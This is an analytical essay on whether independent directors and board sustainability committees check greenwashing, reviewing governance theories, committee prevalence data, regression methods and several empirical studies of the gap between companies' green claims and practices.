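# Board independence and sustainability committees as checks on greenwashing

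## Greenwashing, company boards and sustainability committees

Greenwashing is the practice of presenting a company's environmental conduct as better than it is. Companies accused of it often point to their independent directors and to the board committee that oversees sustainability. This response assumes that these people catch false or flattering claims before the company publishes them, but they may simply approve whatever the executives put in front of them. The question is therefore whether a green claim is more likely to be true when a board with independent directors and a sustainability committee has approved it. The same question now applies to the board safety committees of companies that build advanced AI models, though those committees have a much shorter record.

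### What counts as greenwashing

Academics have not agreed on a definition of greenwashing. *The agency of greenwashing* (Ghitti, Gianfrate and Palma, 2023) lists several competing ones. The Oxford English Dictionary defines it as disinformation that an organisation spreads to look environmentally responsible. Greenpeace defines it as misleading consumers about a company's practices or a product's benefits. Some scholars also include selective disclosure, where a company publishes its good news and leaves out the bad, so a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate.

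Researchers disagree mainly about whether greenwashing must be deliberate. Some hold that it must. Others, following the management scholar Frances Bowen, reply that nearly every environmental practice has a material side and a symbolic side, and that sorting companies into liars and honest reporters misses most of what happens. Intent is also hard to establish. A researcher with a database can see that a company's claims exceeded its record, but not what its managers knew, and a company may omit a figure simply because it never collected the data. A broad definition that doesn't require intent is more useful for studying boards, because an overstated emissions cut misleads investors just as much when a plant manager made an honest mistake, and a careful reviewer ought to catch it either way.

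Researchers try to measure the gap between what a company says about its environmental or social conduct and how it performs, which many papers call decoupling. A related distinction separates substantive measures, which change what the company does, from symbolic ones, which change only how it looks. To measure the gap, a study needs one number for what the company says and another for what it does. Ghitti and colleagues, for instance, compare companies' self-reported greenness with later environmental controversies and sanctions. Many studies take one or both numbers from ESG ratings, which are commercial scores of a company's environmental, social and governance record, built largely from what the company reports. No regulator governs how agencies construct these scores, the methods can be opaque, and some agencies give credit for having a sustainability committee.

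A company can also narrow the gap between its environmental claims and its performance by claiming less, without polluting less. Delmas, Arzumanov and colleagues (2026) found in *The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2026* that the share of large American companies publishing a sustainability report fell by 6.8 percentage points in 2025, the first fall in four years of tracking. Some of the companies that stopped reporting kept their environmental programmes running. A narrower gap therefore indicates more honesty, but not necessarily less pollution.

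### The board and its independent directors

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the executives who run the company day to day. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and large spending, and signs off the accounts. Boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, met 7.1 times on average in 2025, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025). Directors get most of their information about the company's emissions from the executives they supervise.

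Independent directors are supposed to make board supervision effective. An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company. Under the New York Stock Exchange's *303A.02 Independence Tests*, a director qualifies only if the board itself determines that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, a law firm guide, lists commercial, banking, consulting, legal, accounting, charitable and family ties among those that can count. The exchange also requires a majority of the board to be independent.

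Some ties prevent a director from counting as independent. One is having worked for the company within the last three years, according to Vail Resorts' *Standards of Director Independence*. Another is payments between the company and the director's employer above a threshold, which differs between the two big American exchanges. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent*, the NYSE threshold is $1 million or 2% of the other firm's revenue, whichever is greater, while Nasdaq's is $200,000 or 5%. For example, if a director is an executive at a supplier that has revenue of $100 million and sells the company $3 million of goods a year, the director fails the NYSE test, where the limit is $2 million, but passes the Nasdaq test, where it is $5 million. Researchers' databases add their own definitions, so studies can classify the same director differently.

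None of these tests covers what a director knows about emissions or waste. They also no longer distinguish American companies from one another very well, because the chief executive is the only non-independent director on 65% of S&P 500 boards, according to Spencer Stuart.

### What a sustainability committee can do

Boards hand detailed work to committees of a few directors. A sustainability committee is one responsible for environmental or social matters. Chu, Li and Zou (2025), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Committee*, found 704 different names for such committees in a single database. The typical committee in their sample has four or five members. Compared with the board as a whole, these members are more often women and more often company insiders, with about the same expertise in the subject. Independent directors and a sustainability committee are therefore two different safeguards,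 which need not involve the same people.

How much a committee can decide alone depends on what the board delegates to it, usually in a written charter. Delaware, for example, where most large American companies are incorporated, lets a board delegate nearly all its powers to a committee, with exceptions such as changing the bylaws. American law goes further for the audit committee, requiring it to hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor itself.

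The sustainability committees that Chu and colleagues describe have weaker mandates. The French reinsurer SCOR created a committee in 2017 to examine the company's social responsibility strategy and action plans, follow them up and propose action. A year later the board also gave it the job of examining the company's non-financial performance declaration and studying the company's ratings. The firmest verb in the mandate, "ensure", applies to a policy on non-discrimination and diversity. Indian law requires companies above a certain size to have a committee that recommends, reviews and monitors social responsibility policy and spending. A committee with a mandate like these can call in executives, demand figures and send a draft back with objections, but it has to persuade the full board, or the committee that sets pay, to fund a cleaner furnace or cut a bonus over a missed emissions target.

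### How a sustainability report reaches the public

Companies don't all have to follow the same procedure, but large ones tend to prepare their sustainability reports in similar steps. Staff at plants and offices record fuel, electricity, waste and injuries. A central sustainability team adds up the records, converts fuel and power into tonnes of carbon dioxide using standard factors, and estimates anything that wasn't measured, such as suppliers' emissions. Communications staff write the accompanying text, lawyers review it, and senior executives approve it. The draft then goes to the sustainability or audit committee, which recommends it to the full board before the company publishes it.

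By the time directors see a sustainability report, other people have already chosen its topics, the base year for every comparison and the wording. A director who doubts a figure has to ask for the calculations behind it, and has to know enough to recognise when to ask.

Some companies also pay an outside firm to check their sustainability report, which is called assurance. In reasonable assurance, the standard for financial accounts, the firm runs broad and detailed tests. In limited assurance, it runs fewer tests and looks only for signs that something is materially wrong. The OECD's *Global Corporate Sustainability Report 2025* counted almost 12,900 listed companies that disclosed sustainability information in 2024. Of these, 42% obtained assurance. Among the companies with assurance, 56% had limited assurance and only 17% had reasonable assurance for at least one item. In the United States,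 Delmas and colleagues found 111 large companies that claimed assurance without naming the provider. The OECD's *Factbook* on corporate governance finds that 90% of the jurisdictions it covers now require listed companies to disclose sustainability information, but only 60% have requirements for assurance. Because outside firms check sustainability claims much less thoroughly than profit figures, more of the checking falls to the board.

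### How common the committees are

Most listed companies have no sustainability committee. Chu and colleagues followed 18,643 companies from 2002 to 2018 and found that the share with one rose from 8.54% to 10.58%. Over the same period, 98% had an audit committee, which most countries require. These figures exclude India and South Africa, where the law requires some form of sustainability committee and 68% and 83% of yearly company records, respectively, show one. The share varies widely among countries with no such law. It is about 7% in the United States and 6% in the United Kingdom, compared with 30% in Canada and 28% in Brazil.

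Newer counts range from 6% to 60%. The OECD's 2025 report covers all listed companies, its *Responsible Business Outlook* (OECD, 2026) covers the 10,000 largest, and Spencer Stuart tracks the S&P 500.

| Count | Companies | What qualifies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chu and colleagues, 2018 | Listed companies worldwide, without India and South Africa | A board committee with a relevant name | 10.58% |
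| OECD, 2024 | Listed companies worldwide | A board committee that oversees sustainability | 13% |
| OECD, 2026 report | The 10,000 largest listed companies | A committee or team of the board or of senior managers | 60% |
| Spencer Stuart, 2025 | S&P 500 | An environment, health and safety committee | 15% |
| Spencer Stuart, 2025 | S&P 500 | A public policy or social responsibility committee | 6% |

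Company size explains much of the variation in how common sustainability committees are. The 13% of companies that had a committee in 2024 made up two-thirds of the world's stock market value, up from "more than half" in the OECD's *Global Corporate Sustainability Report 2024* (2024). Large companies have more directors to share the work and more outsiders watching them, and Chu and colleagues found that larger companies were more likely to have a committee in every version of their analysis. A study that samples only a leading stock index therefore covers the companies most likely to have one.

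Differences in definition explain most of the remaining gap. The 60% figure includes groups of senior managers who may not be directors, as does the indicator in Refinitiv, a commercial database used in this kind of research. Counting committees by name misses boards that gave the job to an existing committee, which is the usual arrangement in the United States. Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones report in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* that separate sustainability committees are rare and that the duty mostly falls to the committee that nominates directors. This is why Delmas and colleagues can describe board oversight of climate strategy as nearly universal even though only 15% of S&P 500 boards have an environment, health and safety committee. Chu and colleagues defend counting by name, arguing from conversations with board members that a board that doesn't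 add sustainability to a committee's name probably gives it a lower priority. That is plausible, but an audit committee is used to testing numbers and might well scrutinize a sustainability report more closely.

The committees also cluster by industry. Spencer Stuart finds that 45% of utilities and 43% of energy companies in the S&P 500 have environment, health and safety committees, compared with 1% of financial companies and 1% of information technology companies. Because utilities and energy companies tend to emit more, a simple comparison of average emissions at companies with and without a committee would make committees appear to increase pollution.

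### How to read a regression

Researchers deal with this problem by regression, a method for estimating how one thing varies with another while holding other things constant. A simple one for the gap would look like this:

gap = a + b × committee + c × size + d × profit + error

Here "committee" is 1 if the company had a committee that year and 0 if not. Software finds the values of a, b, c and d that fit the data best. The number b is the coefficient on the committee. If the gap runs from 0 to 100 and b is −3, companies with a committee have a gap 3 points smaller, on average, than companies of the same size and profit without one. Many studies use the logarithm of emissions, which makes the coefficient roughly a percentage difference, so −0.05 means emissions are about 5% lower.

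Each coefficient has a standard error, which measures how much it might vary by chance. With a standard error of 1, a coefficient of −3 has a plausible range of about −5 to −1, and researchers call it statistically significant. With a standard error of 3, the range is about −9 to 3, which includes zero, so the result is not significant. In that case, researchers can't determine from these data whether committees make a difference.

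Size and profit are control variables in the equation. They keep differences due to size or profit from being mistaken for effects of the committee. Controls work only for factors that someone has measured, and nobody has a good measure of, for example, how much a company's founders cared about the environment.

Fixed effects solve part of this problem. With a company fixed effect, the regression compares each company with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the company, measured or not. A year fixed effect does the same for anything that affects all companies at once, such as a recession. When Chu and colleagues compared companies with one another, the more profitable ones were more likely to have a sustainability committee. Once they added company fixed effects, the relationship reversed, and a given company was more likely to have a committee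 when its own profits were down. They suggest that some boards may adopt a committee as a remedy or to appease investors.

With company fixed effects, the estimate depends on companies that gained or lost a committee, because those that always or never had one provide no direct evidence of its effect. Fixed effects also cannot remove the influence of things that change at the same time as the committee. Suppose a new chief executive who wants to cut emissions orders new equipment and asks the board to set up a committee. When emissions fall, the regression counts the fall as an effect of the committee. This is the problem of selection, in which companies that choose a committee already differ, or are already changing, in ways not recorded in the data. Chu and colleagues find lower emissions and fewer injuries after companies adopt committees, but concede that they cannot rule out selection.

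## Why a board might correct a green claim or merely approve it

Knowing how a committee could change a company's claims helps in judging whether selection explains a result. Economists and sociologists have several explanations of what boards do, mostly developed with profits, schools or hospitals in mind. These explanations imply different responses to a flattering sustainability report, and different findings would count against each.

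### Directors with reputations to protect

Agency theory starts from a conflict of interest. Managers run a large company mostly with other people's money, so they bear little of the loss from choices that benefit themselves. For example, a flattering environmental claim may earn an executive a bonus for meeting an emissions target, while the shareholders lose money later if a regulator or journalist exposes it.

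*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) describes how large organisations limit this problem. It divides a decision into four steps: proposing it, ratifying it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. Fama and Jensen argued that where managers don't bear the financial consequences of a decision, the people who propose and carry it out should not also ratify and monitor it. For a sustainability report, the board's role is to approve the executives' claims and later check them against the company's record.

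The arrangement fails if outside directors side with the executives. Fama and Jensen argued that outside directors have reason not to, because most hold senior jobs elsewhere and their careers depend on a reputation for good judgement. Serving on a board lets them demonstrate that judgement to other employers. Employers can believe this signal when directors' fees are small and a breakdown of control, ending in a hostile takeover, would badly damage a director's standing.

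This argument is strongest where exposure is likely and expensive. It is weaker for most green claims, because a misleading statement about recycling rarely leads to a takeover, so the threat has to come from lawsuits, regulators or the press. The directors Fama and Jensen describe also protect shareholders' money, and shareholders can gain from an exaggerated claim if it raises the share price and nobody finds out. Ghitti and colleagues found that companies that greenwash more have lower market values. This suggests that shareholders lose on average, but struggling companies may simply exaggerate more.

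If agency theory is right, companies with more independent boards should have narrower gaps between their green claims and their practices than otherwise similar companies. Directors who approved false claims should also find it harder to get board seats later. If other companies kept inviting them, the incentive that Fama and Jensen relied on would be missing.

### Directors who gain from a green image

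Concern for reputation can also make directors less willing to correct a green claim. Ghitti and colleagues suggest that independent directors may want the company to look greener than it is, because a green reputation helps them win further board appointments. They offer this as a possible explanation for their finding that companies with more independent directors greenwashed more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seat on the board of an admired green company is worth 1 to a director and that a scandal would do the director 5 worth of harm. If the chance of exposure is p, approving an exaggerated claim has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 1 − p × 5, or 1 − 6p, which is positive when p is below one in six. Outside firms check most sustainability reports lightly or not at all, so a director might well expect the chance of exposure to be that low.

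The way directors get their seats may also tempt them to approve a green claim rather than correct it. Fama and Jensen accepted that executives often nominate outside directors, and thought this natural in a well-run company because executives know what expertise the board lacks. But a director who hopes for more nominations may prefer to be known as easy to work with.

Comparing directors at different stages of their careers could test this explanation. Directors about to retire have little use for another appointment, so they should be stricter than those still seeking board seats. If both groups approved equally exaggerated reports, career motives would be a poor explanation.

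### Expertise and contacts

Resource dependence theorists see a board mainly as a source of what the company lacks, such as knowledge, advice and connections. Hillman and Dalziel (2003), in *Boards of directors and firm performance*, combined this view with agency theory. They argued that directors' knowledge and connections, which they call board capital, affect how well a board both monitors and advises, and that the effect depends on directors' incentives. This is a sensible correction to agency theory for green claims, because an honest director can still miss a misleading figure. A director who has run a cement plant might notice that reported emissions fell because the company sold a kiln.

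Chu and colleagues extend the argument to sustainability committees. A separate committee gives the board a reason to recruit people with relevant experience, and gives environmental groups, local communities and regulators someone to talk to. It also gives directors time to discuss the subject. They cite a study of American listed companies between 1996 and 2010 that found 2.3 committee meetings for every meeting of the full board. Members of a small group find it harder to leave the work to others, and they are less likely to run out of time before they reach emissions.

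They also list the drawbacks of forming a committee: suitable directors are scarce, existing directors may already be overworked, and the rest of the board may hear less about a subject once a committee takes it over.

A further difficulty is that a good public image is itself a resource, and *Talk or walk?* (Taglialatela, Miroshnychenko and colleagues) includes it among those that directors can provide. A former environmental campaigner on the committee may improve the company's image without changing its report. If committees with expert members brought better press and higher ESG ratings, but left the gap between claims and performance as wide as committees without them did, that would count against the hopeful version of resource dependence theory.

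### Committees that audiences expect

Institutional theorists are more sceptical, arguing that a company may set up a committee because investors, regulators and customers expect a responsible company to have one. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations win support by adopting the offices and procedures that society considers proper, whether or not these improve the work. Their examples include safety departments and No Smoking signs, which protect an organisation against charges of negligence even if nobody enforces the rules.

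Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to keep their daily work separate from their official structure, which they called decoupling, because close inspection would reveal where the two differ. Managers leave technical matters to professionals, state goals vaguely and turn inspection into a formality. Outsiders go along with this, including boards of trustees, who accept credentials and vague goals at face value. A sustainability committee that acted this way would hear a presentation every quarter and approve the report, but work at the plants would not change.

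Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling in some organizations more than others, because it is easier when outsiders can't judge the product. They contrasted schools with car makers, whose customers and regulators can inspect each car. By the same reasoning, a committee should find it easier to approve a vague promise to respect biodiversity without scrutiny than a false figure for sulphur dioxide from a chimney that a regulator meters.

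Meyer and Rowan also thought that structures adopted for show could have real effects, because people who publicly support a structure often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. A company might create a committee to look good and then appoint a conscientious manager to serve it, who asks the plants for better data. So a suspicious motive for adopting a committee isn't enough to show that the committee is useless. Chu and colleagues found that companies were more likely to have a committee when their industry peers did, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, but companies also copy practices that work.

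Legitimacy theorists ask what kind of approval a company wants. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) distinguished three kinds of legitimacy: pragmatic, which rests on the audience's self-interest; moral, which rests on its judgement that the organisation is doing right; and cognitive, which comes from people taking the organisation for granted. A manufacturer that cuts packaging because a big customer insists on it gains pragmatic legitimacy, and needs to tell almost no one except that customer. A company that wants moral legitimacy has to join the public debate, so it publishes reports and signs pledges.

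Taglialatela and colleagues use this distinction to explain why some companies communicate more than they act, while others act more than they communicate. They stress that the first kind of company isn't necessarily misrepresenting anything. A long, accurate report about a modest programme can therefore look like greenwashing in a study that compares the amount of communication with the number of green practices.

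The strongest evidence against the sceptics would come from the companies they trust least, those that adopted committees mainly because of outside pressure. If emissions or injuries fell at these companies afterwards, it would be hard to argue that such committees have no effect on operations.

### Outsiders depend on insiders for facts

All of this assumes that directors know, or can find out, what is going on at the plants. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which directors often can't. Executives have information that directors lack, and their goals differ slightly from what is best for shareholders. When outsiders control the board, executives withhold some of that information because they know the outsiders will use it to make a decision the executives dislike. If the information is important enough, shareholders do better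 with insiders in control.

An earlier draft, Harris and Raviv's 2005 working paper of the same title, applies the model to an audit committee that approves an earnings report. The same reasoning fits a claim about emissions:

true figure = a + p

figure the managers want to publish = a + p + b

Here p is the part of the truth that outside directors can learn, a is the part that only managers know, and b is the exaggeration. The directors want the published figure to be as accurate as possible, and the harm from an error equals the square of the error. They can accept the managers' figure, which is off by b, or set their own without knowing all of a.

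Suppose managers want to overstate a cut in emissions by 2 percentage points, and the directors' uncertainty about the true cut has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the directors accept the managers' figure, the squared error is 2², or 4. If they ignore the managers and use their own best guess, it averages 5², or 25. They could reduce that average by listening to the managers before choosing a figure themselves, but in the model never to as little as 4, so they accept a figure they know is exaggerated.

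The directors can't just subtract 2, because managers who expected this would add 4, and the directors would then have to subtract more. So managers can credibly convey only something vague, such as whether the cut was large or small.

In this example it makes no difference whether outsiders or insiders control the committee, because the managers choose the figure either way. But if the managers wanted to exaggerate by 6 points, accepting their figure would lead to a loss of 36, so outside directors would overrule them. In this model, an independent committee stops large exaggerations but allows moderate ones.

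Adding more outside directors may not help. In the main model, outside directors have to work to apply their general knowledge to the particular company, and all of them benefit if any one does so. The more of them there are, the more each is tempted to leave the work to someone else.

The model's weak point is its assumption that directors can learn what managers know only if managers tell them. Directors could also learn it from a regulator's meter, fuel bills or an independent engineer. Fama and Jensen expected boards to seek information about top executives from the managers below them. Raheja, in *Determinants of Board Size and Composition*, modelled another solution, in which outside directors get inside directors to reveal what they know by using their power to choose the next chief executive.

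That solution requires some inside directors. Boumosleh and Reeb (2009), in *Inside directors, managerial competition*, argue that having executives other than the chief executive on the board helps outsiders get information, because the chief executive no longer controls all of it. They found that boards with a larger share of insiders paid the chief executive less, although the benefit shrank as the number of insiders grew. Their evidence concerns pay and influence, so it may not carry over to environmental claims. On most S&P 500 boards, the chief executive is now the only insider, which is close to the worst case. Sustainability committees have a larger share of insiders, so they may hear more about the plants, but from people with more reason to defend the report.

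Harris and Raviv's argument would be much weaker if companies with more independent boards published more accurate claims even about things that only insiders can measure. It would also be weaker if giving directors their own source of data made no difference.

### Four conditions for correcting a claim

In *Can Directors Impact Performance?*, Nicholson and Kiel compared agency theory, resource dependence theory and stewardship theory (in which managers are trustworthy by default) with what happened at seven companies. Each theory explained a particular case, but none explained the general pattern. The study was about company performance rather than green claims, but the theories above also seem to describe different parts of one process more than they compete.

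To correct a false claim, a committee needs access to the data that contradict the claim, the expertise to understand them, the willingness to object, and the authority to stop publication. Harris and Raviv's argument is mostly about access, and resource dependence theory is mostly about expertise. Agency theory and the argument about green reputations lead to different conclusions about whether a committee will be willing to object. Institutional theorists doubt that a committee created for show will have much authority or use what it has.

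Suppose a committee sees the relevant data for 60% of false claims, understands the data in 50% of those cases, objects in 70% of the cases it understands, and can stop publication in 80% of the cases where it objects. These are illustrative figures, not estimates. The committee would then correct 16.8% of false claims (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about one in six.

| Case | Access | Expertise | Willingness | Authority | Share corrected |
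| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.168 |
| More willing to object | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.216 |
| Better access to data | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.252 |
| More expertise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.302 |
| More willing, but less access | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.144 |

The stock exchanges' independence rules mainly affect directors' willingness to object. In this example, even a committee that always objected when it understood a problem would correct only 24% of false claims. If executives shared less with tougher directors and access fell from 60% to 40%, the committee would correct fewer claims than before.

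The ranking of the improvements depends on the starting values. Raising expertise to 0.9 helps most here partly because expertise starts lowest and so rises furthest. If each factor rises by 0.2 instead, the results are much closer, at 0.216 for willingness, 0.224 for access and 0.235 for expertise.

The four numbers can be multiplied only because each applies only to claims that passed the earlier steps. A researcher who measured each step separately, across all false claims, could not multiply the results, because the steps affect one another. For example, a director who understands emissions accounting knows which records to ask for and may also be less embarrassed to object. With separate measurements, the committee could correct as many as half the false claims (0.5, the lowest of the four figures) if the same claims passed every step, but might correct none if the failures fell on different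 claims.

The example also leaves out lawyers and assurance firms, who may catch a false claim first, and the risk that a nervous committee will cut true claims along with false ones. The most serious omission is deterrence. Executives who expect hard questions may tone down a claim before the committee sees it, leaving a good committee little to correct. Minutes with no objections could therefore come from a good committee or from one that approves whatever it receives.

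## Studies of independent directors and the gap

Agency theory predicts a smaller gap at companies with more independent directors. But more independence may leave the gap unchanged or even widen it if the arguments about green reputations and withheld information are right. Researchers test these predictions by relating the share of independent directors on each board to a measure of the gap.

Of four studies that report the size of the effect, two found wider gaps at companies with more independent directors and two found narrower gaps. Keresztúri (2024), in *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement*, called the evidence on boards and greenwashing inconclusive. Most of the effects are small, though, and the studies measure the gap in such different ways that they don't directly contradict one another.

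### The largest American companies

Ghitti and colleagues studied the 500 largest public companies in the United States between 2012 and 2017 and measured the gap in six ways. One measure compares Refinitiv's rating, which gives companies credit for environmental commitments, with a ranking by the magazine Newsweek that focused more on results. A company that scored 60 with Refinitiv and 40 with Newsweek had a gap of 20. Another compares Refinitiv's rating before and after its deductions for scandals.

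Three more measures use Violation Tracker, the non-profit Good Jobs First's database of penalties imposed by American authorities. Under the simplest, a company counts as greenwashing if its Refinitiv rating is above its industry's median and it is penalised for an environmental violation in the same year. The other two require an above-median number of violations or above-median fines. The sixth measure is how much Refinitiv, Newsweek and the rating agency S&P disagree about a company, on the theory that raters disagree more when a company's claims and conduct differ.

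| Measure of the gap | Average | Change with ten points more independence | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refinitiv rating minus Newsweek rating | 17.3 points | +2.2 points | 0.57 |
| Refinitiv rating before and after deductions for scandals | 10.4 points | +0.8 points | 0.33 |
| High rating and a violation | 10% of cases | +2.2 percentage points | 0.59 |
| High rating and many violations | 8% of cases | +2.0 percentage points | 0.55 |
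| High rating and large fines | 8% of cases | +1.9 percentage points | 0.57 |
| Disagreement among raters | 0.14 | +0.002 | 0.0025 |

The average board in the sample had 11 directors, so ten percentage points of board independence is about one seat. A company with one more independent director and one fewer non-independent director was about 2 percentage points more likely to combine a high rating with an environmental violation, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 3 points. That isn't negligible compared with an average of 10%, but board independence would be a poor way to identify greenwashers. All the variables in the equation together explain only about a tenth of the variation in this measure.

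Five of the six measures show a positive link, but they aren't five separate confirmations. All five use Refinitiv's rating, so any flaw in it affects them all. The three measures based on violations also overlap heavily, because a company with an unusually large fine must have had a violation.

The sixth result, on disagreement among raters, is also weaker evidence against the other five than it looks. The effects can be compared as fractions of each measure's standard deviation, which describes how widely companies differ. Ten points more independence goes with an increase of 0.09 standard deviations in the difference between the Refinitiv and Newsweek ratings. The estimate for disagreement among raters is 0.03, with a plausible range from about −0.05 to 0.10, so an effect as large as the one on the ratings gap is still possible. Raters also disagree for reasons unrelated to greenwashing,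 such as giving different weights to water use and carbon emissions.

The violation measures have the advantage of using events outside a rating agency. But the simplest one treats all violations alike, even though penalties in the sample ranged from $5,000 to $5 billion. A chemical company with a good rating and one late permit would count as greenwashing, while a company that dumped waste abroad might not, since the database covers American authorities. A penalty can also come years after the conduct, by which time some directors may have left. A high rating is also a rating agency's opinion, so the company may never have made a false claim.

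### What the American comparison leaves out

Ghitti and colleagues included industry and year effects but not company effects, so they couldn't rule out other lasting differences between companies with more and less independent boards. They found associations and said they couldn't tell which way the influence runs. For example, a company might appoint independent directors to reassure investors after regulators fine it.

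The researchers tested some other explanations. Companies with rising carbon emissions had wider ratings gaps, and those headquartered in Democratic-voting states had narrower ones. Controlling for both factors did not remove the link between board independence and the gap. This makes it less likely that rising emissions or local politics explains the link, but unmeasured characteristics still could.

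The sample also contains few boards dominated by insiders. On average, 85% of directors were independent, and half of the observations lay between 80% and 92%. On an 11-member board, that range is roughly nine to ten independent directors. The study mostly compares boards that have one non-independent director, usually the chief executive, with boards that have two or three. It therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a company controlled by its executives brought in a majority of outsiders.

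This makes it more plausible that a board loses information when it loses insiders, as Boumosleh and Reeb's argument implies. If a retired banker replaces a head of operations on the board, the board becomes more independent but may hear less about the plants. Ghitti and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that directors want a green reputation to help them win further appointments, but this would produce the same result. They did not compare directors seeking more seats with those about to retire, so their figures can't separate the two explanations.

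### Communication and practice in 58 countries

Taglialatela and colleagues compared a much wider range of boards, following 3,483 listed companies in 58 countries from 2002 to 2020. On average, 57% of a board's directors were independent, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. The study left out several industries, including finance, pharmaceuticals and retail, because the data on green practices didn't fit those businesses well.

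They made two lists of yes-or-no questions from Refinitiv's data. The list for practice has 17 questions, such as whether the company reports initiatives to reduce waste, has processes for saving energy, or uses environmental criteria to choose suppliers. The list for communication has eight, including whether the company publishes a sustainability report, follows standard reporting guidelines, has signed the United Nations Global Compact (a voluntary pledge on responsible business), and hires an outside auditor for its report. They put both totals on a common scale and subtracted the practice score from the communication score. A positive number means the company communicates more than its practices would suggest, relative to other companies.

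Companies with more independent boards communicated more relative to their practice. The gap was 0.17 higher (standard error 0.02) for a fully independent board than for one with no independent directors. Adding company effects reduced this difference to 0.10 (standard error 0.03), so lasting differences between companies seem to account for about 40% of the original association. The association that remained after removing those differences is better evidence than a comparison of different companies alone could provide.

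Judging by the range of the communication scale, one more "yes" on its list of eight is worth about 0.35. With company effects, ten points more independence goes with an increase of 0.01. If 35 companies each raised their boards' independence by ten points, this estimate implies about one extra "yes" among them, such as one company signing the Global Compact. Such a small effect can still be statistically significant because the sample has almost 28,000 yearly observations.

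They also tried the generalised method of moments, a technique that includes the gap from earlier years and uses older data to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of the gap for an effect of the board. The coefficient on independence was then only 0.02, and its standard error of 0.01 makes it borderline. This seems much smaller than 0.10, but it covers only the first year. The equation carries most of each year's gap into the next, with coefficients of 0.98 on last year's gap and −0.14 on the gap the year before. If a board became more independent and stayed that way, the effect would build up to:

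0.02 / (1 − 0.98 + 0.14) = 0.125

That figure is close to the estimate with company effects. It is approximate because the published coefficients are rounded, but the two methods agree more closely than one would expect from their coefficients.

### Why more communication may not be greenwashing

Taglialatela and colleagues interpret the result as a search for moral legitimacy, which need not involve misrepresentation. Their equation supports that caution because it holds a company's green practice constant. The gap is communication minus practice, so with practice fixed, it can grow only through more communication. In effect, they found that among companies with similar practices, those with more independent boards publish and pledge slightly more. This isn't evidence that the boards neglected the practices.

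Some items on the communication list might make greenwashing less likely. If the independent directors of a paper company doubt its water figures and insist that an outside auditor check the report, the company gains a "yes" for communication and its measured gap widens, although readers now have better reason to trust the report. A company also gets a point for having a sustainability committee or team. Signing the Global Compact, by contrast, can be an empty gesture, as critics of greenwashing suspect. The total combines all of these items, so it can't show which kind of communication independent directors favour.

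The practice list has a similar problem because it depends largely on what companies say they do. A company earns a point if it claims to have a process for improving energy efficiency, even if its energy use rises. A company that exaggerates its practices would score higher on them and appear to have a smaller gap. The study is therefore better at showing how companies divide their attention between kinds of sustainability activity than at detecting false claims.

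The study tested board independence, size and the share of women in separate equations, so it is unclear which of them matters. More independent boards tended to have more women, and boards with more women had wider gaps. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that the share of women could account for about a quarter of the 0.17 associated with independence before company effects are included. It would have been better to put all the board characteristics in one equation, as Ghitti and colleagues did.

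Without controls, the correlation between independence and the gap was −0.03, so companies with more independent boards had very slightly smaller gaps. The positive result appears only after adjusting for company size, existing practices and other factors. Adjusting is legitimate, since a raw correlation can hide an effect, but it makes the finding depend heavily on having chosen the right adjustments.

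### Two studies that found narrower gaps

Yu, Luu and Chen (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*. They studied 1,925 large non-financial companies in 47 countries and territories from 2012 to 2016. They used Bloomberg's disclosure score, which rises with the amount of environmental, social and governance information a company publishes, to measure what companies say. They used the performance score from Asset4, a database now belonging to Refinitiv, to measure what companies do. They put both scores on a common scale, subtracted performance from disclosure, and compared each company with the average for its sector.

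Companies with more independent directors had smaller gaps, as did companies with more institutional investors such as pension funds. Yu and colleagues argue that both groups scrutinise managers and so deter greenwashing. They estimate that raising the proportion of independent directors by 1% cuts greenwashing by 0.85%. The greenwashing score averages close to zero and is often negative, so a percentage change in it has no clear meaning. They probably mean that the score falls by 0.0085 for each percentage point of independence. They control for corruption, political rights and national income but include no company effects, so selection is as much a problem as in the American study.

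A more basic difficulty is that Bloomberg's disclosure score counts information whether it is flattering or not. If two steelmakers have equally poor records, and one publishes its injuries, water use and emissions in full while the other publishes almost nothing, the first gets the higher greenwashing score, although its readers are better informed. An independent director who persuaded the second company to publish its bad figures would therefore raise its greenwashing score.

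This score is still somewhat useful, because a company can hide a bad record behind a long report. But the score could fall because performance improved or because the company disclosed less, and Yu and colleagues attribute the whole result to better scrutiny. Their explanation would be much easier to judge if they had shown the effect of independent directors on disclosure and performance separately.

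Ma and Ahmad (2024), in *Do board characteristics impact greenwashing?*, applied almost the same measure to 587 manufacturers listed in Shanghai, with 5,283 yearly observations from 2014 to 2023. They too found that greater board independence was associated with a smaller gap. The coefficient on independence was −0.04 in the model with company effects and −0.014 using the generalised method of moments. Both were statistically significant, although the article doesn't give standard errors.

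This effect could be tiny or large, depending on how the regression measured independence. The article's summary statistics give independence as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the regression used that scale, ten percentage points more independence would reduce the gap by 0.004, which is negligible compared with the gap's standard deviation of 1.29. If it used percentage points, the reduction would be 0.4, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than any effect in the other studies. The strong raw correlation between independence and the gap, −0.38, fits percentage points better, but the article doesn't confirm which scale the regression used. It also reports one coefficient involving sustainability committees as positive in the text and negative in the table.

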